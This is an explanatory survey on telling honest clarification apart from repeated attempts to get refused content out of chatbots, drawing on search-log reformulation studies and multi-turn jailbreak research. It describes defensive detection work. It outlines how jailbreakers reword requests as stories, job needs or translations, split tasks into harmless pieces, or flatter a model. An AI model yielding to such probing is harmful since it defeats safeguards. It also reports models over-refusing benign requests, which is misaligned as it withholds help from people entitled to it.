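# Detecting repeated attempts to obtain refused content from how users reformulate their requests

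## The problem: telling a second try from an attack

A refusal is a response in which a chatbot declines all or part of a request. AI companies train their models to refuse when an answer could help someone do harm, and many also run filters, which are separate programs that score messages for danger and block those above some threshold. After a refusal, some users give up, some explain what they meant, and some keep changing the request until they get an answer. A company that wants to stop the last group without punishing people who merely explain themselves has to tell the two groups apart, often from the series of messages alone.

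Deliberately getting past a refusal is commonly called "jailbreaking". NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's own user "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs", and gives refusals as the example. This definition depends on the user's intent, which cannot be reliably determined from a message. Jailbreaking has become harder, but the *International AI Safety Report* (2026), which more than 100 experts contributed to, notes that users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. But people also rephrase requests when they have been misunderstood.

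### Two people and a locked car

Ruth and Colin each ask a chatbot, in the same words, how to open a locked car without the key. The chatbot refuses both. Ruth replies that her keys are on the driver's seat and asks what a roadside service would do. Colin asks for the method again, as a scene in a short story. When the chatbot refuses, he says he needs it for his job. After another refusal, he presents the request as a translation task.

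Each of these messages could be innocent. Crime novelists write scenes with stolen cars. Locksmiths and tow-truck drivers open other people's vehicles for a living, and their training manuals need translating. But Ruth's explanation is also one of the first a car thief would think to make up. A reviewer who saw only one message from either person would have no good grounds for calling it an attack. The opening messages are identical, so a program that scores each message alone has no basis for telling Ruth from Colin.

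The messages look different when read in order. Ruth has stopped asking for the method. She wants to know what a service does, and a phone number might satisfy her. Colin keeps asking for the method but changes his reason, citing a story, a job and a translation. Few people have all three reasons within ten minutes, but some do. Colin may be a locksmith who writes fiction in the evenings, or he may be locked out of his own car and trying excuses until one works. His messages are evidence of what he wants, but they are far from proof of why he wants it.

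### Reformulation, clarification and probing

A *reformulation* is a changed version of an earlier request that serves the same underlying need. Ruth and Colin both reformulate. A *clarification* is a reformulation that corrects a misunderstanding, supplies context or narrows the need. Ruth's reply supplies context. *Probing* is repeatedly trying to get refused content by changing the request but not the content sought. That content is the user's *goal*, however they word the request. Colin's goal stays the same throughout: he wants the method. The *post-refusal turn* is the user's next message after a refusal, and Ruth and Colin first behave differently in that turn.

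Users reformulate requests in several ways, and most reformulations have nothing to do with refusals. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), a paper on training models from user conversations, includes a chat in which a user asks for phone wallpaper ideas, the chatbot provides them, and the user sends the same request again with the word "best" added. The user wanted something better but didn't say what that would be.

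People also resend a request unchanged, which is strictly a retry rather than a reformulation. This can be quite reasonable, because the same model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers the same prompt, as Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, shows from chat logs. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) used logs of people writing stories with chatbots to compare what users did after refusals and after answers. Among sensitive prompts, 17% of those that followed a refusal repeated the same text within two hours, against 8% of those that followed an answer. Resending was therefore roughly twice as common after a refusal, but a fair amount of it also happened after an answer.

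Some of those users sent their text again in a new conversation thread, so a *session* has to be able to span more than one chat window. It is the set of requests that a system treats as one user's attempt to meet one need. The system can't observe the need directly, so it has to guess which requests belong together, and a wrong guess can split Colin's four messages into four unrelated requests.

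How often honest people end up in Ruth's position depends on how well models infer a user's purpose from the first message, and the evidence suggests they do this poorly. Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, built a test from 398 requests that look harmful but have a harmless purpose. They simulated the user's follow-up messages and scored 14 models on the share of the information the user needed that each eventually supplied. The first reply covered between 10.5% and 37.6% of it across models. When the user stated the harmless purpose in the opening message, the range rose to 25.1–72.1%, so the models had withheld much of the information because they misread the purpose, not because they lacked it. Clarifying over several turns brought the range to 37.0–75.2%.

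Ruth is right to try again, but the same test shows why her case is hard to separate from Colin's. Zheng and colleagues distinguish follow-ups that clarify (giving a legitimate purpose, asking again with that purpose up front, moving to a related topic) from follow-ups that only push back or reword. Colin asks again and says up front that the request is for a short story. His message belongs with the clarifications if the story exists, but it would read the same if there were no story. Zheng and colleagues raise this worry and address it by assigning every simulated user a harmless purpose in advance, using purposes that human annotators had checked. A company running a live chatbot has no such labels for its users.

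Accepting every explanation is also unsafe. For all 14 models, in conversations where the user clarified the request, the worst reply scored 0.6 to 2.4 points higher for harm on a five-point scale than the first reply. Part of that increase comes from comparing the worst of many replies with a single reply, and the score also rose, by less, in conversations where the user clarified nothing. The users in these conversations were honest by design, but a dishonest user who gave the same explanations would get the same replies.

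### The limits of judging one message at a time

A filter that judges one message at a time gives the tenth request in a row the same score it would have got as the first. This works well enough against someone who asks bluntly for something dangerous, but poorly against someone who spreads the attempt over several messages. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) describes attacks whose messages look comparatively benign in isolation, and *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) finds the same mechanism in several otherwise quite different types of attack. It cites tests in which skilled human attackers, over several turns, succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that single-message attacks beat less than 10% of the time. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) concludes that a detector has to take the dialogue history as input.

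Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured this weakness in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They took questions on biology and computer security that leading models consistently refuse, and had a model break each one into smaller questions that look harmless. They did the same with questions that the models readily answer. Then they ran Llama-Guard-3-8B, an openly available filter from Meta, on the smaller questions. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that the filter ranks a randomly picked harmful prompt above a randomly picked harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The filter scored 0.60 on the smaller questions and 0.71 on jailbreak prompts, which disguise the request but keep all of it in one message. Training the filter on examples of the attacks it would be tested on raised these scores to 0.76 and 0.89.

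Colin's requests resemble the jailbreak prompts more than the pieces of a split-up task, because he asks for the same content in a new setting, while a person who splits up a task asks for different content each time. These numbers therefore suggest that the filter would catch Colin more easily. They may overstate its chances, since a program generated the test's jailbreak prompts and Colin's polite requests probably show fewer signs of an attack. Newer filters may well score higher, but no amount of training on single messages will let them distinguish a novelist's request for a scene in a short story from a thief's, because the two requests look the same.

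Detection does improve when the detector judges a request along with earlier ones, which researchers call *stateful detection*. When Brown and colleagues gave Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model, a user's most suspicious prompts as a set, its AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The specially trained filter gained much less from the same change, from 0.76 to 0.79, so the benefit depends on how well the detector can use the history.

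Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem using a different approach in *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues*. They passed whole dialogues to five existing moderation models, which could attach a warning to the user's message before it reached OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Multi-turn attacks succeeded 83% of the time on average with no moderator and between 66% and 79% of the time with one. GPT-4.1 could ignore the warnings, so the moderators may have detected more attacks than these figures suggest. Kuo and colleagues' own moderator, trained on multi-turn dialogues with human labels for every turn, lowered the average to 41%. Catching Colin requires access to the whole sequence, but a detector also needs to know what to look for in it.

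### How good a detector has to be

Two numbers describe how well a detector of probing works. *Recall* is the share of real attempts that it flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of harmless sessions that it flags. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) tests a scoring rule that adds up suspicious signs over a conversation. The rule flagged 534 of 588 attack conversations, a recall of 90.8%, and 121 of 10,066 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 1.2%. The harmless conversations came mostly from real ChatGPT logs, but Corll wrote nine of the attacks by hand and assembled the rest from sentences in a collection of adversarial prompts. The rule caught nothing in two further collections, where the attackers used innocuous language. This failure is the more worrying result for the locked car example, because Colin may not use any suspicious wording.

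Even with a false positive rate of 1.2%, most of a detector's flags can be wrong if the *base rate*, the share of all sessions that are real attacks, is low. In Corll's test the base rate was 5.5%, and about four flags in five were correct. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works through an example with a lower base rate, for a system that guards against deception in calls and messages. If 1% of 100,000 interactions are attacks, and the system stops 90% of attacks and leaves 99% of harmless interactions alone, it intervenes correctly 900 times and wrongly 990 times, so only 47.6% of its interventions are correct. The same arithmetic applies to chatbots. If one session in a thousand were a real attempt, a detector with Corll's rates would catch 91 attempts in 100,000 sessions but also flag roughly 1,200 harmless sessions, so about 7% of its flags would be correct.

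AUC doesn't reflect any of this, because it stays the same whatever the base rate. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) therefore argues that developers should fix a false positive rate that a public service can sustain, then report how many attacks of each type the detector still catches. For a chatbot with millions of users, that rate is probably well under 1%, and most of the users wrongly flagged would be people like Ruth.

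A milder form of this problem arose in search engines long before chatbots. People reword a query when the results disappoint them, and researchers have used the logs to work out whether a searcher was stuck, was looking around, or had only now managed to say what they wanted. Those logs are a limited guide to telling Ruth's session from Colin's, because a searcher who rewords a query usually has no reason to hide what it has in common with the last one, and Colin does. He kept the method and changed nearly everything around it, so a detector that counts shared words may fail to link even his second message to his first. It would need other signals that still connect his requests after he changes the wording.

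## Reformulation: how people change a query

Search engine logs, which hold each query with its time and any result the user clicked, gave researchers their first large record of people asking for the same thing more than once. Hearst (2009) describes the usual pattern in *Query Reformulation*, a chapter of a textbook on search interfaces. People start with a general query, look at a few results, change the query, and repeat until they are satisfied or give up. Since the 1990s researchers have sorted those changes into types. If honest users and probing users changed their requests in different ways, a detector could simply flag the types of change that probing users make.

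### Sorting changes by words or by meaning

Bruza and Dennis (1997), in *Query Reformulation on the Internet*, classified 1,040 queries by hand. Their categories describe how the user changed the text, by adding, deleting or replacing a word, correcting the spelling, or changing punctuation or capitals. Anyone can check such a label by comparing the two queries, but it leaves out what the user was trying to achieve.

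Lau and Horvitz (1999) sorted queries by meaning instead. In a *generalization* the user asks for something broader than before, and in a *specialization* for something narrower. They used "reformulation" for a third class, in which the user replaces words without clearly broadening or narrowing the request. The word usually covers all three classes.

Researchers have often inferred how a query's meaning changed from which words were added or removed. Huang and Efthimiadis (2009), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Query Reformulation Strategies in Web Search Logs*, compare earlier schemes in a table that matches generalization with removing words and specialization with adding them. This correspondence is only approximate. In an example from *Automatic Taxonomy Extraction from Query Logs with No Additional Sources of Information* (Fernandez-Fernandez and Gayo-Avello, 2015), a user searches for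 "outdoor activities" and then for "camping". The second query is narrower, but it is also shorter and shares no words with the first. For the same study, judges labeled 3,000 pairs of queries that came from the same session and shared no words, and they found a generalization or specialization in 421 of them, about 14%.

Their work also uses a class that the three-way scheme lacks, the *parallel move*, in which the user turns to something related but different, such as flights to Dublin after a hotel in Dublin. Whether a parallel move serves the same need depends on how broadly one describes that need. The two Dublin queries serve the same need if it is a trip to Dublin, but not if it is a bed for the night.

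Rieh and Xie (2006) used more abstract categories, based on whether a change affects a query's content, its format, or the kind of resource the user wants. Huang and Efthimiadis left this scheme out of their table because they could not easily match its categories to concrete edits. This difficulty is a problem for anyone trying to detect probing, who would want to find changes that leave the content alone.

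Jim Jansen and his colleagues at Penn State used six states: Lau and Horvitz's three, a new query, a query made with the search engine's assistance, and a state they called content change. For a 2009 paper by Jansen, Booth and Spink, the team analysed nearly a million searches and built models to predict a user's next change, according to *If at first you don't succeed, let the search engine try* (2009), a news report on the work. They wanted search engines to offer a better query before the user had to think of it. Such models would also suit a detector, because they treat a session as a sequence in which one change makes another more or less likely.

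All of this research concerns very common behaviour. Huang and Efthimiadis cite three figures for how common, which differ partly because they count different things:

| Figure | Search engine | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | AOL | queries that modify the user's previous query |
| 37% | Dogpile | the same, with identical repeats left out |
| 52% | AltaVista | users who reformulated their queries |

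A user who reformulates one query in fifty barely raises the share of queries that are reformulations, but counts fully towards the share of users who reformulate. A detector that treated any reformulation as suspicious would therefore have flagged about half of AltaVista's users.

### Thirteen rules for the AOL log

Huang and Efthimiadis wrote a program to identify the type of each change. They used a log of 36 million queries that AOL, an internet provider with its own search page, released in 2006. The program compares each query with the same user's previous one and tries thirteen rules in a fixed order. The first rule that fits determines the type. If none fits, the program counts the query as new. The examples below are theirs, some shortened.

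| Order | Type | When the rule fits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Word reorder | same words, different order | seattle pizza palace → pizza seattle palace |
| 2 | Whitespace and punctuation | only spaces or punctuation differ | wal mart → walmart |
| 3 | Remove words | the user drops words | yahoo stock price → price yahoo |
| 4 | Add words | the user adds words | eastlake home → eastlake home price index |
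| 5 | URL stripping | only parts of a web address differ | a site's full address → its name |
| 6 | Stemming | words differ only in their endings | running over bridges → run over bridge |
| 7 | Form acronym | initials replace the words | personal computer → pc |
| 8 | Expand acronym | words replace the initials | pda → personal digital assistant |
| 9 | Substring | the new query is the start or end of the old one | is there spyware on my computer → is there spywa |
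| 10 | Superstring | the old query is the start or end of the new one | nevada police rec → nevada police records 2008 |
| 11 | Abbreviation | in each pair of words, one is the start of the other | shortened dict → short dictionary |
| 12 | Word substitution | the replaced words are related in meaning | easter egg search → easter egg hunt |
| 13 | Spelling correction | at most two characters' worth of edits | reformualtion → reformulation |

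The order of the rules matters because many changes fit more than one. Someone who searches for "bridge" and then "bridges" has changed a word ending, extended the query and made a one-character edit, so rules 6, 10, 11 and 13 all fit. The program records this change as stemming because it checks that rule first.

Word substitution is the only rule that deals with meaning. It relies on WordNet, a hand-built database that records, for instance, that a laptop is a kind of personal computer. The spelling rule uses *edit distance*, the number of characters a person would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Two swapped letters count as two edits, so a limit of 2 covers most typos, but not "ametuer" for "amateur". Huang and Efthimiadis accepted such misses because a higher limit would have linked more unrelated queries.

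Huang and Efthimiadis tested the rules by going through the queries of 100 users by hand. Leaving out exact repeats, they had 9,091 pairs of consecutive queries and judged 2,483 of them (27.3%) to be reformulations. The program's precision, the share of pairs it flagged that really were reformulations, was 98.2%. Its recall, the share of real reformulations it found, was only 61.3%. It wrongly flagged 28 pairs, 27 of which they thought were debatable. One hard case of this kind is a search for American Airlines followed by one for Delta. The user may be comparing prices for one trip or looking up two separate companies, and the log doesn't show which.

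Because the program has low recall, its counts understate how often AOL's users reformulated their queries. Across the whole log, it found 3.4 million reformulations and 16.1 million new queries, a reformulation share of 17.5%. Correcting for the program's measured precision and recall raises that share to about 28%, close to the share found by hand.

The log also records clicks, which roughly indicate whether the previous query had worked. When the user had clicked a result for the earlier query, word substitution led to another click by about three to one. When the user had clicked nothing, a substitution more often than not led to no click again. Spelling corrections showed the reverse pattern, helping most after a failed query. The same type of edit can therefore occur in quite different situations, so a detector needs to take the preceding reply into account. A chatbot's operator can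 judge more reliably than Huang and Efthimiadis could whether the earlier request succeeded. A user who clicks nothing may have read the answer on the results page, whereas a refusal leaves little doubt that the user didn't get everything they asked for.

### What the rules missed

The program missed 962 reformulations, and Huang and Efthimiadis looked at a random 200 of them:

| Why the rules missed it | Cases |
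|---|---|
| Semantic rephrasing | 108 |
| Two changes at once | 46 |
| Three changes at once | 14 |
| A single change that its rule was too narrow to catch | 32 |

The last group is mostly misspellings beyond the two-edit limit (15) and related words missing from WordNet (11). Better rules and a bigger dictionary would fix many of these.

Semantic rephrasing is harder to detect. One user asked how to calculate nutritional values, then searched for a Weight Watchers calculator. Linking the two queries requires knowing that Weight Watchers is a diet programme whose members add up the values of what they eat. If the sample is typical, about 520 of the 2,483 reformulations, or roughly one in five, were of this kind.

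Users sometimes make several changes at once. One user searched for "lane county gabrage" and then for "lane county garbage disposal", correcting a word and adding another. The program has a rule for each change and could catch this by combining the rules, but the result would depend on the order in which it applied them. Huang and Efthimiadis also ruled out combining word addition with word removal, because a program that allows any number of both can turn every query into every other query, and would call them all reformulations. Some part of the request has to stay the same for a new query to count as a reformulation.

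These users had no reason to disguise what they were looking for, but they still changed their queries enough to escape the rules nearly 40% of the time, because people have many ways of asking for something. Recall would presumably be lower among people trying to make each request look different from the last. This result also means that a complete change of wording is poor evidence of concealment.

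Counting shared words also causes the opposite error. *Identifying Web Search Query Reformulation using Concept based Matching* (Hassan, 2013) gives the example of "hotels in New York City" and "weather in New York City". The queries share four of their five words, so a program that counts shared words would treat the second as a reformulation of the first, although the user wants two different things. To avoid this, Hassan splits each query into a *head*, the thing the user wants, and *modifiers*, which narrow it down. Here the heads are "hotels" and "weather", and "New York City" is a modifier.

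Hassan tested this on about 6,000 pairs of queries from a commercial search engine. Three judges, who could see the results and clicks, labelled each pair. A classifier using standard measures of text overlap, along with timing and search results, was right 82.9% of the time. Replacing the overlap measures with heads and modifiers raised that to 87.6%, mostly by removing false matches. The judges also sorted the reformulations into four types. Narrower requests and the same request in different words were more common than spelling corrections and broader requests. Searchers therefore often do what Colin does, which is restate a request without changing what they want.

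### Words kept, dropped and added

In *A Term-Based Methodology for Query Reformulation Understanding*, Sloan, Yang and Wang (2015) tracked individual words instead of sorting reformulations into types. They counted a word as retained if it appeared in two consecutive queries, removed if it appeared only in the first, and added if it appeared only in the second. Their data was 3,467 pairs of consecutive queries from the TREC Session Track, a set of search sessions recorded for research. Queries averaged 3.25 words, excluding common words such as "the". On average, users retained 2.13 of those words, removed 1.12 and added 1.24. In a third of the pairs, they kept every word of the first query.

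The words a user keeps from one query to the next probably show what the user wants, but they change over a session. One session starts with three queries about gun control, covering opinions, the US government and current affairs. The user then searches for "gun violence us" and finally for a law centre that works to prevent gun violence. Each query resembles the ones next to it, but the first and last share only the word "gun". Across the data, Sloan and colleagues found that queries were less similar the further apart they were in a session, and that no fixed core of words lasted from start to finish. A detector that compares every request with the first will therefore fail to link the later ones to it. If it compares only neighbouring requests, it can keep linking them without detecting that the user has moved far from the original need.

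Most of the words people add to a query seem to come from what they already know or have in mind. About 57% of the added words appeared nowhere in the previous results, neither in the extracts on the results page nor in any page the user had opened. Another 24% appeared only in extracts from results the user hadn't clicked, and nearly 19% appeared in pages the user had opened. These last two shares may overstate how much people borrow from results, because an opened page contained almost a thousand words on average and some will match by chance. The participants were searching on topics the organisers had set, so they may also have taken some words from their instructions.

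Users can also pick up words from a chatbot's reply. If the chatbot suggested calling a roadside service when it refused Ruth's request, her question about what such a service does follows up on that suggestion. That would count in her favour, but a detector could take it into account only if its input included the refusal as well as her two messages.

### From queries to prompts

Chatbot users can comment on the last answer, which a search box doesn't allow. A follow-up such as "Make it shorter" shares no words with the request before it and makes no sense without it. Reformulation types drawn from search logs therefore cover only part of what chatbot users do.

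*Prototypical Human-AI Collaboration Behaviors from LLM-Assisted Writing in the Wild* (Mysore, Das and colleagues, 2025) covers about 318,000 English sessions in which people wanted help with writing. The sessions came from two large collections of chats, one from Microsoft's Bing Copilot and the other from WildChat, a public research collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. A language model labelled each user message as an original request or one of eleven kinds of follow-up, and a statistical method then identified which kinds tended to occur together.

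A small set of patterns accounted for 80–85% of the variation between sessions, and most patterns consisted largely of a single kind of follow-up. People restated or elaborated on the request, asked questions about the answer, asked for more versions, or had the chatbot change the style or add material. Restating the request accounted for the most variation in both collections, and Mysore and colleagues compare it to reformulating a search. Praise, complaints and thanks each appeared in only 1–5% of sessions, so a detector can't count on honest users to explain what was wrong with the last reply.

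The analysis counts how often each kind of follow-up occurs in a session but ignores the order. The order may not matter much for studying how people write, but it matters in the locked car example because the case against Colin depends on him giving each new reason after a refusal.

*The Garden of Forking Prompts*, whose figures on resent prompts came up earlier, takes a closer look at one kind of request. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* covers people who had chatbots write stories and who edited the whole prompt instead of commenting on the result. It describes each edit by a direction and a target. The four directions are adding, removing, changing and extending, where extending means continuing the story from where the prompt left off. The fourteen targets fall into four groups:

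- **Story content:** plot, dialogue and setting.
- **Characters:** description, name, gender, culture, backstory, the replacement of one character by another, and the fictional universe they belong to.
- **Language:** wording, and genre or style.
- **Instructions:** directions to the model, and the arrangement of the prompt.

Of nearly 166,000 labelled edits, 44% changed something, 34% added something, and extensions and removals made up about 11% each. These users edited the plot in 40% of cases, the wording alone in only 15%, and genre or style in under 4%, so they mostly edited a prompt because they wanted a different story.

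The edit data can't establish that honest users rarely change a prompt's packaging while keeping its content, so they don't justify treating such edits as suspicious. The researchers grouped prompts by shared three-word sequences and required an overlap of at least one half between linked prompts, so a prompt rewritten from scratch to get the same story would have dropped out of the data. Semantic rephrasings of this kind made up more than half of the sampled misses in the AOL log. Mysore and colleagues looked within single conversations, so they would have missed edits made across conversations. Among the edited story prompts, 94% had their closest earlier version in another conversation.

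### The locked-car messages, sorted

Ruth's reply and Colin's three new attempts can all be classified with these schemes, though the story-editing labels fit only by analogy.

| Message | By meaning | As a chat follow-up | As a prompt edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth: keys on the seat, what would a roadside service do? | parallel move | elaborates and asks a question | adds backstory, changes the content |
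| Colin: a scene in a short story | same request, put differently | restates | changes genre or style |
| Colin: needs it for his job | same request, with a reason | elaborates | adds backstory |
| Colin: a translation task | same request, put differently | restates | changes genre or style |

No single type of edit in the table shows that a user is probing. Ruth and Colin both elaborate by adding backstory. She mentions her keys on the driver's seat, and he mentions his job. The rules for search queries would count both edits as specializations if the users had simply added words to their original requests. Colin's other two messages use a type of edit that Ruth doesn't, but Hassan's judges found that type to be one of the most common among ordinary searchers.

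The thirteen AOL rules would do little better. If Colin repeats his first message and adds that he wants it as a scene, the program records added words. If he rewrites the request from scratch, probably no rule fits and the program counts it as new. Ruth's reply would probably count as new too. A simple count of shared words might link Ruth's reply to the original request more strongly than Colin's, because she is still talking about her car and her keys, while he can fill a scene with other things.

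Colin and Ruth still differ in that only Colin keeps asking for the method. Rieh and Xie's distinction between content and format comes closest to capturing this, if format can include a story or a translation, but Huang and Efthimiadis found that scheme too abstract to turn into rules. Hassan's heads and modifiers are easier to compute, and they would separate Ruth's question about a service from her question about a method. They could fail with Colin, though, because the head of "a story about opening a locked car" is "story", and the method he has wanted all along is now part of a modifier.

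## Struggling, exploring and clarifying: why honest users persist

Colin asks for the same method four times. Search logs contain many users who do much the same, mostly for ordinary reasons, even though no search engine has refused them anything. Some can't find what they need, while others find plenty and continue because the subject has many sides. A search company would like to tell the two groups apart, since only the first needs help, but both produce a long run of related queries.

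### Two kinds of long session

Hassan, White and colleagues (2014) distinguished exploring from struggling in *Struggling or Exploring?*, using logs from Microsoft's search engine Bing. In an *exploring* session, the user has an open-ended task and is learning about several sides of a subject. In a *struggling* session, the user has difficulty finding the information they need, though they may still find it in the end.

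In their example of struggling, a person spent 35 minutes searching for information about tax software. The person asked whether one company's program would work for more than a year, how to file 2012 taxes with it, whether it worked for one year only, and whether people have to buy new tax software every year. Three of the four queries were much the same question. Their exploring user searched for career advice, then articles about employment issues, then professional career advice, and finally asked what a résumé is.

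The study used four weeks of logs from March 2013 and kept only sessions with at least three different queries on one subject. Paid judges reviewed every query, click and time in 3,000 of these sessions and labelled 40% as exploring, 36% as struggling and 23% as exploring with some difficulty. By this count, users had trouble in about 60% of long sessions.

| Feature | Exploring | Struggling |
|---|---|---|
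| Different queries per session | 4.50 | 4.36 |
| Similarity to the first query | falls as the session goes on | stays fairly high |
| Words added and removed | more | fewer |
| Clicks per query | more, clearly so from the fourth query | fewer |
| Time on clicked pages | longer | shorter |

The difference in the number of queries between struggling and exploring users was small enough to be chance, so counting attempts can't separate the two groups. Query similarity could separate them. Hassan and colleagues measured it as the share of distinct words that two queries have in common, counting misspellings and related words as matches. Exploring users moved away from their first query by dropping old ideas and adding new ones, while struggling users stayed close to theirs. Struggling users also swapped words for related ones slightly more often, but that difference could have been chance too.

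In struggling sessions, the time users spent on clicked pages rose towards the end, but when the last query was excluded, it fell as the session went on. Many of these users apparently left page after page quickly, then found the right one and stayed there.

Hassan and colleagues then trained a program to tell struggling sessions from exploring ones. Always answering "exploring" would have been right 64% of the time. The program reached 73.6% from the first query alone, partly because some subjects, such as software downloads, were associated with struggling and others, such as shopping for clothes, with exploring. It reached 80.4% after three queries and 81.7% at the end of the session, so most of the useful evidence had arrived by the third query, although the average session had only four or five. By the end of the session, the most important features were those that described how each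 query differed from the one before.

These figures measure agreement with the judges, who weren't the people searching. A judge who believes that near-identical queries signal struggling will label sessions accordingly, and the program will learn that belief. Hassan and colleagues acknowledge this risk. *Towards a Better Understanding of Query Reformulation Behavior in Web Search* (2021) avoids it with a field study that collected searchers' own feedback, including their reasons for each reformulation. It reports that their behaviour varied with the type of task. Judging from outside is even harder under the definition Luo uses in later work on detecting struggle, which requires the searcher to feel something like frustration or annoyance as well as to make a significant effort.

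### What a quick rewording says about the last answer

Ahmed Hassan had already studied single steps within a session. In *Beyond Clicks*, Hassan, Shi and colleagues (2013) asked whether a user's next query could show that the previous one had failed. Search companies usually judged this by clicks, but people click on results that turn out to be useless, and people who read the answer on the results page don't click.

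They began with a week of searches by many users. When the next query shared a word with the last one and came within five minutes, the click rate for the earlier query was 39% below average, but when it came later, the rate was 29% above average. A similar query that comes later often continues the earlier search, as when someone looks at Christmas crafts for children and then searches for snowman crafts. Shared words therefore suggested failure only when the second query came quickly.

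Even together, similar queries, short gaps between them and a lack of clicks can wrongly suggest that a user is failing to find answers. Someone who looks up the heights of one celebrity after another types very similar queries in quick succession and may click nothing, because the results page gives each height.

In a firmer test, judges decided whether the first query in each of about 6,000 pairs had met the user's need. A program that predicted failure whenever the next query was a reformulation was right 79.2% of the time. A program that treated any click as success was right only 38.9% of the time. Counting a click as success only if the user stayed on the page for 50 seconds raised that to 60.6%, about the same as always predicting failure, since roughly 60% of the queries had failed. Using clicks and reformulations together gave 84.2%.

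When the reformulation program predicted failure, it was right 97.6% of the time. This is partly because *Beyond Clicks* defines a reformulation as a change made in the hope of better results, and people who hope for better results are usually unhappy with the ones they have. The program also missed about a third of the failures. Some dissatisfied users give up instead of sending another message, so there is no reformulation to detect.

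The same work includes 7,628 search tasks that 218 users had rated themselves, which gets round the problem of outside judges:

| Queries in the task | Tasks the user rated a success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 81% |
| 3 | 77% |
| 4 | 74% |
| 5 | 71% |

Longer tasks failed more often, probably because they were harder. But most people who tried five times still got what they wanted, which gives honest users a good reason to keep trying.

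Among tasks of the same length, queries in failed tasks were more alike and came faster, on average 73 seconds apart compared with 91 seconds in successful tasks. Users who succeeded had often found a new term on a page they opened and used it in their next query, while those who failed had learned little from their results and seemed to be rephrasing the same need.

This closely matches the definition of probing, except that nobody had refused these users anything. Honest people reword their requests slightly and in quick succession when they are stuck. A detector that treats this as a sign of bad intent will flag people who are failing to get help, and it will flag more of them when the help is worse.

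### How a struggling session develops

If stuck users had a typical way of proceeding, a detector could at least check whether a suspicious session departed from it. In *Struggling and Success in Web Search*, Odijk, White and colleagues (2015) looked for a typical pattern in a week of Bing logs from June 2014. They selected nearly 7.5 million tasks of three or more queries in which the first two led to no clicks, or only to pages the user left within ten seconds. They counted about 40% of these tasks as successful because the user clicked a result for the last query and then did nothing more on the search engine for at least 30 seconds.

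In one of their examples, a person who wanted to watch a golf tournament first searched for "us open", which was too broad, then added "golf", and then added "live" and the wrong year. In the fourth query, the person dropped the year and asked to watch a live stream, which led to a page that offered one.

Adding a word was the most common change, and in successful tasks it made up almost half of the changes to the first query. Swapping and removing words became more common later. Over whole tasks, added words accounted for 39% of changes in successful tasks and 30% in unsuccessful ones. People who failed made more of almost every other kind of change, including swapping words, correcting spellings, going back to earlier queries and starting afresh with a query that shared no words with the previous ones.

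About one in ten changes was a fresh start of this kind, most often right after the first query or at the very end. Struggling users therefore stay close to their first wording on average, but some abandon it when nothing has worked. This is another reason not to treat a complete change of wording as an attempt at disguise.

The likelihood that a user would continue also rose with each query and was higher in tasks that ended in failure. Odijk and colleagues mention tenacity and sunk cost as possible reasons. The rise may also occur because people who give up easily have stopped by the fifth query. In either case, a user who has tried five times is more likely to try again than one who has tried twice, and ill intent isn't needed to explain this.

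Judges also read 659 of the tasks and picked out the query at which each search turned from struggling to progress. This was the last query in 62% of the tasks. Early on, users tended to add an attribute, such as a place, or to name a particular product or version. Towards the end, they more often replaced or removed an attribute, tried a synonym or switched to a related task. A program for finding the turning point was right 63.5% of the time, barely better than always choosing the last query. Even with the whole session available, it is hard to tell when an honest search is about to succeed.

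Knowing the earlier changes helped in classifying the later ones. A second program sorted each change into the judges' categories. For the first change in a session, it was right 43% of the time, compared with 37% for always guessing the most common category. For the second change, when it also knew what the first had been, it was right 55% of the time, compared with 21% for always guessing the most common category.

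How quickly people reword a request depends partly on what they change. In the AOL log, Huang and Efthimiadis found a median gap of 22 seconds before a spelling correction, 63 seconds before added words and 73 seconds before a word substitution. Short gaps are therefore partly a sign of small edits. In their click data, spelling corrections helped most after poor results, while substitutions helped most after good ones, when the query may only need refining. Adding words was among the most helpful changes in both situations. After a refusal, the closest equivalent to fixing a misspelled query is a clarification that corrects what the model misunderstood.

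### Rephrasing in conversation

People also repeat themselves when a voice assistant mishears them. If it hears "call Ann" as "call Dan", the user may repeat the same words more slowly within seconds, or add a surname. If the assistant mishears only the first attempt, the transcript will show two different requests even when the user said the same sentence twice. A detector that reads transcripts would need some record of recognition errors to interpret such a session.

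Users can be misunderstood when they type as well as when they speak. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), which draws on students' ChatGPT logs, has a category for messages in which the student corrects the chatbot's reading of an earlier request. Many start with "i mean" or "no i meant". One student wanted three metals combined in a single bigger chart, and another wanted to keep a whole essay and cut only about 300 words. These messages are clarifications in the strict sense, and they follow answers rather than refusals.

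In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) examined how common such reactions are. They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS. LMSYS comes from a website where people compare chatbots. They looked for *implicit feedback*, meaning anything in a message that shows what the user thought of the last answer. They counted four negative kinds: rewording the earlier request, saying that the answer is wrong, saying how to correct it, and asking for something it left out.

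In the randomly chosen WildChat conversations, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. Feedback rose similarly in the LMSYS conversations, but its rates there may be too high because the conversations came from an earlier set in which other researchers had already found feedback. Praise was rare in both collections and did not always indicate good intentions. Many of the LMSYS prompts that led to praise came from people who were trying to get past the model's restrictions and complimented it to encourage it.

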